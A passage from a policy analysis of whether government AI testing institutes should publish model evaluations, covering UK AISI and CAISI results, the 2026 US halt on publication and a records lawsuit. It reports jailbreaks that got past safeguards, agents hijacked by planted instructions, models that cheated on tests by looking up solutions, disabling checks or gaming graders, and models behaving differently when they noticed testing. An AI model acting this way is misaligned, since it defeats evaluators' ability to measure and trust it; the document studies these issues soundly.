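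That estimate covers general capability. For hacking, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The strongest open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, was about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on long attacks through simulated networks. The institute regards the long-attack result as weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gave a cyber lag of 6 to 7 months for a newer model, GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so the higher figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

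An average lag can also mislead an official about a particular item. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI of another open-weight model, Kimi K3. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. On 41 recent flaws in V8, a browser component, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the most capable closed models averaged about 20. Criminals would therefore learn less that is new from a log of the network attack than from a log of the browser attacks. The official should check whether an open-weight model can do the specific task, and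 not just rely on the average lag.

In the invented example, suppose an open-weight model that reliably completes the attack is already online. N for the fourth level might then fall from 0.6 to 0.05, which would reduce the expected misuse from 90 points to 7.5. The official should still withhold the test items and log, because C is 25 and publication would ruin the test for later models. But if the institute has already replaced the test, C might fall to 3. The total harm would then be 10.5 points against a benefit of 16, so the official should publish the log.

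If the equivalent open-weight model doesn't exist yet, expected misuse is 72 points for a lag of four months and 126 for a lag of seven, both far above the benefit. Even with the test retired, the benefit of releasing the log would equal the harm only if the open-weight model were about three weeks away. The official could instead hold the log and release it once such a model appears.

A short lag also makes early warnings more valuable. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can act before attackers have similar tools without the same safeguards. If defenders have only four months, publishing a headline finding two months late halves their time to prepare. A short lag can therefore favour publishing the headline immediately and delaying the log. The official can learn much less about algorithms from these figures. A rival can match a model's performance without knowing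 how its developer trained it, so a secret training method may remain valuable after the lag has passed.

### Harms without a known probability

The test requires an estimate of expected harm, but for some harms nobody has a sensible one. Suppose the methods section might help someone cause a disaster that counts as a million points of harm. If the probability of that is one in a million, it adds 1 point to the expected harm of the third level, and the official should still publish. If it is one in ten thousand, it adds 100 points, and the official should not. The official cannot use past records to decide which probability is more accurate.

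The official can at least calculate how large the harm would have to be to reverse the decision. In the example, L for the third level would have to be more than 16 points a month, instead of 10. If experts consider that implausible, the decision is fairly safe. If their estimates range from 1 to 1,000, they know too little about the harm for the inequality to be much help.

A fixed limit may work better than weighing benefit against harm in the worst cases. An agency could refuse to publish any step that would materially help someone build a weapon capable of mass killing, however useful the publication might be. Officials could stretch this limit to cover almost anything, so they would have to say which step the text supplies and why an attacker lacks it.

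### Harmless pieces that reveal a secret together

Testing one item at a time can miss a danger that comes from several items together. For example, a testing institute might report that a model broke into a simulated water company through a certain type of remote-access software. A regulator might mention that three real water companies still use that type, and a purchasing notice might name one of them. Each document tells an attacker very little, so N is low and each passes the test, but together they identify a target and a way to break in.

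The three releases together do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. The official should therefore check a new item against what is already public, including other agencies' documents. A shared register of sensitive releases would help, but the first agency to publish still can't know what the second will publish next year.

AI makes such combinations cheaper to find and use. Software makers sometimes publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The published fixes contained no attacks, but they gave a capable model enough information to build them. An official who estimates N by considering only what a human reader could do in an afternoon may set it too low.

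Almost any fact could reveal something harmful when combined with others, so an agency could also misuse this argument to withhold everything. A reasonable safeguard is to require the official to name the other facts and explain what the combination would reveal. If the official can't do that, the possibility of a combination shouldn't count for much.

### Officials who pay for leaks but not for silence

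Even a good estimate may not lead to a good decision, because the consequences for the official differ from those for society. If a criminal uses a published log, investigators can find out who approved its release, but probably nobody will connect an attack on a hospital with the official who withheld a warning that would have prevented it.

Suppose that, for this reason, the official counts each point of harm from publication three times. In the invented example, the headline still passes, with 50 points of benefit against 21 of harm. The scores fail, with 20 against 24, and so do the methods, with 20 against 42. The public gets only the headline, which it cannot check, and loses the 18 points of net benefit that the scores and methods would have provided with harm counted once.

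Some officials have the opposite incentive, because an institute whose budget depends on public concern about AI may gain from an alarming headline. It may gain less from publishing the methods that would let outsiders question that headline.

To counter both biases, an agency could require a written reason for each level it withholds and a date by which the decision must be reviewed, since more precise calculation won't correct either one. It could also give a vote to someone accountable for the consequences of withholding information, such as the official responsible for protecting hospitals from attack.

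## Publishing model capabilities

UK AISI spent its first two years sharing test results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025 it published an overview that named no models. Four months later it published results for one named model, including the number of attempts. Meanwhile, CAISI was publishing scores for named Chinese models. Officials can learn from these cases the benefits and drawbacks of each level of detail.

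### Two years of tests without names

The Trends Report draws on the AI Security Institute's tests of more than 30 systems. The tests included questions graded by software, simulated environments that a model must work through on its own, and attempts by experts to get past a model's safeguards (the measures that stop it from helping with harmful requests). Models usually attempted each task ten times. Many of the charts plot only the best result so far at each date, so they show the performance of leading models rather than typical ones.

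A model's score means little without a comparison. For chemistry and biology, the institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each and gave them to experts with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. The leading models overtook the experts in biology in early 2024 and in chemistry later that year. By 2025 the best biology score was 60% higher than the experts' score, which works out at about 61% (1.6 times 38%). Few people would guess from the phrase "60% better than PhDs" that the best model still lost almost four marks in ten.

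The comparison group isn't ideal either, because it could include people with four or more years in biosecurity policy, who may know less about laboratory work than a practising biologist. The text also has small inconsistencies. The institute gives the experts' range as roughly 40–50%, although its biology figure is 38%. Its summary describes apprentice-level cyber tasks as needing less than a year of experience, while its glossary puts an apprentice at one to three years. Outsiders can find these inconsistencies only because the institute published its definitions along with its scores.

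On those apprentice-level tasks, the best models succeeded less than 9% of the time in late 2023 and 50% of the time two years later. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, the kind that typically requires a human with ten years' experience. Models did less well on a simulated network where an attack has nine stages. The institute published results for the first three stages, and success rates were low on the second and third. It also estimated how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is doubling, and has since revised that estimate twice, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

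The institute reports that non-experts who used a frontier model to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet. It does not give the two groups' success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have, which is a large effect but 2.7 times the success rate rather than 4.7 times.

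The safeguard results are probably the most useful to a company choosing a model. The institute found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. Finding one for biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on one model and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. But basic, widely available methods still worked on some recent systems. Safeguards were often much weaker outside biology, and more capable models were not noticeably harder to jailbreak.

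The institute doesn't say which model took 10 minutes. It doesn't label any models or companies, and says this is because it wants to illustrate trends rather than compare developers. It also withholds details of its high-risk tasks, including some of its methods, to prevent misuse.

The second omission is easier to defend, because a description of a dangerous laboratory task could tell a misuser which steps matter. The institute justifies leaving out names only by saying what kind of report it wanted to write, and this omission has a real drawback, because a hospital cannot avoid the weaker model without knowing which one it is. A better argument, which the institute doesn't make, is that naming the model would send attackers to it. That argument is strongest before the weakness is fixed. Because the expert broke the weaker model with a publicly known method, many attackers could have found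 the weakness too. The institute could reasonably have given the developer time to fix the problem and then published the name.

### What a name and a run count add

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but restricted access because it considered the model dangerous. AISI then published its own results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute first used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025. It had five runs at each challenge and up to 50 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) per run.

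The harder test was "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the part involving ordinary office computers, so the failure is poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

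Published test results are of little use for checking a developer's claims unless they name the model. Anthropic stood to gain commercially if people thought its model was unusually powerful, and sceptics suspected exaggeration. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, treated the institute's work as independent support for Anthropic's claims. Epoch AI later compiled the public evidence on both sides, including the objection that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on a range of cyber tests and its launch did not cause a catastrophe.

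The methods also helped defenders. The institute plotted the number of completed steps against the number of tokens used, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. Willison quotes the writer Drew Breunig, who concluded that defenders must spend more on finding flaws in their systems than attackers will spend on exploiting them. The headline finding alone could not have supported that conclusion. The institute itself gave more basic advice, such as to install security updates, control access and keep logs.

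It also explained that nobody was defending the simulated network and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. In the press coverage, Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* led with the completed attack, while Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, led with the uncertainty and wrote that the jury was still out. Publishing the test conditions lets careful readers see where a headline goes too far, even though it doesn't prevent alarming headlines.

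The evaluation probably did little to advertise the model to attackers, since Anthropic had already announced it and most attackers couldn't get access. Publishing a finding about an open-weight model is riskier, because naming the downloadable model that is best at hacking saves criminals from having to compare models, and nobody can recall the copies. Still, skilled criminals will test several models themselves, while many defenders won't test any. The case for publishing only a general finding is strongest when a widely available model has a weakness that its developer can still fix.

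Published results could also spur competitors and set off a race, as Bostrom warned. But Anthropic's rivals had the company's own announcement to react to, so the government's score can't have added much. If the institute had revealed an unannounced capability, rivals might have learned that something they thought impossible was within reach. In that case, an official could warn defenders without naming the developer, as Ball and Kokotajlo proposed.

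### How tests get spoiled

Most of the remaining detail is in the test items and transcripts. Publishing these can spoil a test even if developers never train on them, because a model may look up the answers during the test.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) describes how CAISI searched its old transcripts for cheating. Cybench is a public set of hacking challenges from past competitions, and contestants have posted many of their solutions online. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 searched for these solutions and submitted the answers they found. Because the models look up answers during the test, even challenges written after a model's training can be spoiled.

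CAISI calls this solution contamination and distinguishes it from grader gaming, in which a model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. In one case of grader gaming, a model was supposed to exploit a particular software flaw to make a server stop responding. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the scoring software counted this as a success.

| Test | Kind of cheating | Minimum share of runs solved by cheating |
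|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | Looking up newer code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks in the code | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Crashing the server another way | 4.8% |

The highest rate was on CAISI's private test. Keeping a test private can stop a model from finding the answers, but it doesn't fix a badly designed scoring system, and it means fewer people can notice the flaws. CVE-Bench's developers had published an updated version that closed several of these loopholes, and CAISI decided to adopt their changes. CAISI also knew to check for models looking at future versions of code because other users of SWE-bench Verified had reported the problem.

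This is good evidence for publishing methods so that other laboratories can find errors, but an institute can do that without publishing every item. It can release a few retired items, or the software that runs the tests without the tests themselves. CAISI released its improvements to AgentDojo, a framework for testing whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent. It argues that such tests need new attacks anyway, because a new model may resist the old ones and still have weaknesses of its own. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, is starting a programme that gives researchers a sequestered environment for evaluation, which could let outsiders check a test without taking a copy of the questions.

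### The DeepSeek evaluations and trade policy

CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, raised the separate question of whether readers can trust a government that has an interest in the result.

CAISI published the first in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests, some public and some private. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cyber. With a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents based on it were 12 times as likely as those based on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar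 performance, and that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented this as a comparison of American and "adversary AI" and said relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan had instructed CAISI to study and publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models.

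Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation a political hit piece. He develops open models without safeguards, so he has an interest too. He argued that nobody could reproduce the private tests, and that CAISI should have included other open models, such as Meta's Llama, as well as older American ones. He objected that CAISI looked for Chinese political bias but not American bias. He also accused it of failing to distinguish clearly between DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and its downloadable models, which can run without sending data anywhere.

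Some of Hartford's criticism is mistaken. CAISI did include an American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, and its cost figure compares the expense of reaching similar performance, not the price per token as he assumed. But he is right that the government chose the subject for political reasons and that Lutnick's statement sounded like an advertisement for American products. This gives readers more reason to ask how CAISI chose its tests, though it doesn't make the scores wrong.

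CAISI's next major DeepSeek report, on V4 Pro in May 2026, was better in this respect. CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. The report doesn't mention Hartford's criticism, but these steps answer part of it.

The report covers cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

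**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))**

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI converted abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, the method therefore predicts that Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 more than 90%.

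On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was roughly level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. This is a useful check on a developer's claim, but the size of the gap depends on which tests are used and how they are weighted. CAISI gave its five subjects equal weight. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on one mathematics test, by 97% to 92%, and lost to it in cyber, by 32% to 46%, though V4 Pro's cyber score was an estimate from part of the test.

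An outside comparison by Epoch AI makes the eight-month estimate more plausible. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps from four to 14 months. CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest comparable American model on five of seven tests. That result went against the 2025 message about cost, which makes it harder to dismiss CAISI's findings as simple propaganda.

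Hartford's complaint about missing comparisons is still partly justified. CAISI's chart compares countries, but Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, describe the result as a widening gap between open models and the American frontier. Many leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, so a chart by country can't separate the effect of country from that of openness. Legislators could cite it whether they were considering restrictions on Chinese models or on open models. Adding a line for American open-weight models would help distinguish the two effects.

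### Why the same model can get different scores

A model's capability score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting its best performance. In an experiment for the Trends Report, UK AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one model. The model's success rate on cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it could reach 25% success with about 13% of the tokens it had needed before. A laboratory that skipped this work would have reported a lower score. But the full method would also help an attacker, so the institute sensibly left it out and described the kinds of change it made and how much they helped.

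The token budget at test time matters for similar reasons. UK AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens on the simulated networks, while CAISI allowed V4 Pro 1 million on its cyber test and counted tokens by a weighted formula. Anyone comparing the two results would be comparing token budgets as well as models. A low budget is fine for learning what an ordinary customer gets, but it may badly understate what a determined attacker could do.

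Safeguards can also lower a score, because a model that refuses a hacking task fails it even if it could complete the task. UK AISI sometimes tests versions with different safeguards from the public one, and its jailbreaks recover most of the ability that safeguards hide. Customers therefore need the score with safeguards, but an official assessing the danger needs the score without them. For open-weight models, the score without safeguards is more important, because anyone who runs the model can get around its safeguards, as NIST (2026) noted in a later evaluation.

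A model's name may also cover several versions. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested a newer version a month after the first Mythos Preview results, and that it completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The "Cooling Tower" result is more convincing evidence of improvement, since no model had finished that simulation before. The rise from three completions of "The Last Ones" to six could be luck, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%, if the attempts are independent.

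A model might also do badly on purpose. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts and found no model reasoning about underperforming unless testers had told it to. In a few cases, though, models noticed they were being tested and behaved differently.

The table lists what a reader needs in order to interpret a capability score, and what the three publications provided.

| What the reader needs | Trends Report | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
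|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Release dates only | Name only | Name and reasoning setting |
| State of the safeguards | Differed between models, no details | No information | No information |
| Number of attempts | Usually 10 per task | 5 per challenge, 10 on the main network | No counts, but margins of error for overall scores |
| Token budget | For some tests | 2.5, 50 or 100 million | 500,000 or 1 million, weighted |
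| Tools and elicitation | Details for one cyber experiment | No information | A named standard agent |
| Basis of comparison | Human experts | Earlier models and estimated human hours | Other models |
| Differences from real use | General warning | No defenders and no penalty for alarms | No information |

A report should also state when the testers chose the tests, whether they checked for cheating, and what they withheld and why. If they changed a test, they should warn readers not to compare the new scores with the old ones, as CAISI (2025) did after expanding its censorship questions for another Chinese model. It also helps to present the government's measurements separately from the developer's claims, as CAISI later did in its report on GLM-5.2.

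None of this requires much space or any dangerous detail. For the invented network attack, the public version could read:

> The model version we tested in March, with its safeguards switched off, took over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. Its predecessor never succeeded. Each attempt had a limit of 50 million tokens, and the model used our standard tools. Nobody defended the network. In two of the successful attempts, we had left a password in a shared folder by mistake. We are withholding the commands and the network design because they could help attackers and we want to reuse the test.

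## Worked case: the US halt to published model evaluations in 2026

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. Less than six weeks later, the press reported that White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing such evaluations. By August the government also had a classified set of thresholds for deciding which models to review, and a review procedure that it showed only to selected companies. Secrecy is much easier to justify for some of this information than for the rest.

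### What Executive Order 14409 covers

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Most of it concerns defending computer systems against attackers who use AI, but Section 3 covers the most capable models.

The order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the main civilian cyber-defence agency to develop a classified process for testing and comparing models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The process also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not otherwise define. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models qualify. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers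 "as appropriate".

Section 3 also calls for a voluntary framework through which a developer could ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. Under the order, the government could have access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to the other trusted partners. News reports often describe this period as the 30 days before public release, but it could end well before then.

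The access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". These terms mainly protect developers. They could stop an agency from publishing what it learned from an unreleased model, but they don't obviously apply to a model that anyone can already buy.

The order doesn't classify the framework, mention CAISI or forbid anyone to publish evaluations. Its benchmarking covers hacking but not, for example, biology. It also states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence for new models. Officials therefore decided to stop CAISI's reports without the order requiring it.

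### The instruction to CAISI

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The article, which the Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies, so the halt only limited who could read the results. Officials also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

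The administration gave little public explanation. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that Cairncross was protecting the American people while promoting innovation, which doesn't explain why a report on a model's abilities would endanger them. The article suggests that models such as Mythos Preview had made officials more worried about cyberattacks, and that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluation. Some colleagues resented this because they thought the order gave work that CAISI already did to a new group.

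The halt was supposed to last while agencies implemented the order, and the deadline for the benchmarking process and the framework was 1 August. But the order also directs agencies to "maintain" the benchmarking process, so an official could claim that implementation never ends. A temporary halt should therefore have an end date.

The figure of more than 40 evaluations in coverage of the May agreements refers to tests that CAISI had completed, not reports it had published. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. Most of CAISI's work was probably not public even before June, and the main evaluations it had published since 2025 were of Chinese models.

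### Who objected

OpenAI had asked for a stronger CAISI a week before the Journal's article, and companies discussed the centre's importance with officials. The companies had their own reasons for supporting it. They already had a relationship with CAISI, and analysts told the Journal that they might worry about security officials delaying their releases. Companies can also support CAISI as a tester without demanding that it publish everything it finds.

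In a letter of 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the administration's security aims and the NSA's involvement, but argued that open findings help other researchers and evaluators, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. His request is modest, since it would let officials withhold a dangerous part of a report as long as they published the rest.

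Budd also wrote that the order lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The text is ambiguous because "such a determination" comes right after the sentence about sharing, but the phrase more naturally refers to the threshold for a covered model. If Budd's reading is right, one intelligence official controls what outside researchers learn from the benchmarking as well as which models it covers.

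Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August and asked for the specific justification for blocking CAISI's reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). His main complaint was that CAISI had stopped publishing on censorship and party talking points in Chinese models. The AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study these and to publish evaluations "as appropriate".

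The June instruction may not explain that omission. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek reported on Chinese Communist Party narratives, but its report on V4 Pro, published a month before the halt, covered five technical subjects and left out censorship. CAISI may have dropped the subject for lack of staff or interest. Khanna was right to ask about future tests, because the public can't tell whether CAISI still runs the censorship tests and withholds the results or has stopped running them.

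### Two reports on Chinese models

CAISI did publish assessments of two Chinese companies' models in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has 8 July on its cover but cites a share valuation from 17 July, so this version can't have come out before then. CAISI and UK AISI released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July and updated it on 12 August.

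The GLM-5.2 report is a proper 21-page evaluation. CAISI found that the model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The developer had placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote. The model refused most openly malicious requests for hacking help, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack.

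The report also gives scores for named American models, including Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't use when Anthropic announced it. On ExploitBench, a public test of how far a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into attacks, the scores were:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21% |

CAISI obtained the American scores with some safeguards switched off, and one would expect a halt on security grounds to cover such results.

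The Kimi K3 note is shorter and less specific about American models. Its text compares Kimi K3 with the average of "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" and doesn't name them. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the American models. The note also gives GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 24% instead of 21%, without explaining the difference.

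But the note was well timed. The developer, Moonshot AI, planned to let anyone download Kimi K3 by 27 July, and the institutes published the note four days earlier, which was short notice but better than a warning after the release. They warned that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks if given initial access, and that its safeguards hadn't stopped it from trying.

CAISI published selectively after the instruction. It released assessments of two Chinese models and included American models only for comparison. A hospital choosing between Claude and GPT would find some useful figures in the GLM-5.2 report, but no dedicated examination of either product's weaknesses.

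Readers see a Chinese model's faults because the model is Chinese. Nobody has published a list of American models' faults, so readers may infer that those models have fewer. This is a problem even though CAISI doesn't seem to have picked the scores to flatter American companies. GLM-5.2 slightly beat Opus 4.8 on two of the three mathematics tests, and none of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2.

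Part of this has an innocent explanation. CAISI can download an open-weight Chinese model without promising its developer anything, whereas it often tests American models under agreements. But it published the American scores in the GLM-5.2 report, so its agreements evidently allowed some disclosure. Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the halt, which would fit both the AI Action Plan and the two reports, but the news reports and the letters to the administration mention no such exemption. It is unclear whether officials intended the evident bias in what reached the public.

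### The framework that only companies could read

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but also unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. An official told reporters that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

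The next day, officials went through the framework with companies at staff-level meetings. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would get the details, and firms without an invitation didn't know what the framework contained. It was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The June order does not require anyone to publish the framework, so keeping it private did not breach the order.

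The secrecy extended to how the framework worked in practice. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor a company had to release the result of a review, or even say that one had taken place. The public could therefore learn of a review if a company thought the news would help it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that his company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive".

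### The information lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organisation, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the text, the participants, the terms and the legal authority behind the programme. It also seeks information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which government and industry coordinate the repair of software flaws. It expressly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds.

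The organisation argued that the records would soon lose their value, because the government might apply the framework to a new model every few weeks. Congress also had to decide whether to renew legal protections for companies that share cyber information, and officials had said GOLD EAGLE needed those protections. In a proposed order, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to make the agencies release all non-exempt records by 30 September, with an index justifying anything they withheld.

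The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came in a letter of 30 October with an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes. The agencies had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page.

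| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cyber information-sharing statute, and privileges for internal advice and presidential communications |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | The same privileges |
| 28 messages to AI companies that name trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same statute, and confidential commercial information |

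The government offered the draft order as the record covering its legal authority, so the public still has no statement of the legal basis. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

In August an official called the framework unclassified. That is hard to reconcile with the claim of national security, which applies only if the framework is properly classified. The official could have been careless, or the agencies could have classified the framework after the request, which the classification rules allow under certain conditions. Either way, officials had already discussed it with company staff, who would need permission to see classified information. The agencies also said that disclosure could cause "grave damage", but the terms in the classification order are "serious" and "exceptionally grave" damage. This may be a slip, but it leaves the level of classification unclear.

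The privilege for internal advice has a similar weakness. It normally protects discussion before a decision, and a finished framework that companies already use looks more like the decision. The government may have a better claim under the privilege for presidential communications, but it would still have to persuade a judge that no sentence in the seven pages can be separated from the secret parts, even one that repeats the published order. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these arguments by 6 November.

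### A new name and a closer White House

The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director of CAISI in April after four days in the post. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST became acting director.

In the autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had begun to call AI "super intelligence", and in October he set up a body to coordinate federal work on it, as the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported. We can't tell from the new name alone whether the centre is allowed to publish.

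A reported change in who supervises the staff could matter more. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, said officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously, and an informal request is weaker than a formal transfer. It also said the centre had stopped publishing its research, which suggests the July assessments did not end the halt.

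Critics told the Associated Press that White House influence could lead the centre to alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that influence could bring prominence and money to the centre, whose $10 million budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Both could happen. The centre was already exposed to politics, since Lutnick had used its DeepSeek results to promote American products. But White House officials negotiate with developers about releases, and an unfavourable test result could embarrass them after they had let a model go ahead.

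Congress could reduce this risk with a publication rule that applies equally to American and foreign models. The rule could, for example, require the centre to publish a basic report within 30 days of a model's release, leaving out only specific parts that a named official had classified. The White House could still supervise the staff, but it would have to justify each deletion.

### Secrecy about results

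The government can use advance knowledge of what a model can do. A columnist in Semafor argued that the framework's real purpose is to give the United States a head start, which could help with both cyber offence and defence and is worth keeping private. If the NSA tests a model with its own attack methods, even a table of scores could reveal something about those methods. Developers may also refuse to share an unreleased model if the government could announce its abilities before they do.

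These are good reasons to delay some results and to classify others permanently, but they don't support a halt on all published assessments, which would include tests of mathematics. They also seem inconsistent with CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, which included Mythos Preview's score on a hacking test. If CAISI could safely publish the score there, it could have published it in a report about Mythos Preview.

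The comparison with Britain supports the same conclusion. UK AISI published its results for Mythos Preview in April and a study of open-weight models in July, during the American halt. The NSA may know of dangers that UK AISI doesn't, but an official who relies on that possibility should at least be able to explain those dangers to a cleared member of Congress.

Keeping test results secret also harms customers when the government acts on them. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities quickly enough, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the last restrictions 18 days later. Five Democratic senators wrote, in a letter released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), that the government had cited an undisclosed security concern, later described as a narrow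 jailbreak finding. A one-paragraph summary of the test result behind the order would have helped customers judge whether to rely on the models again.

### Secrecy about thresholds

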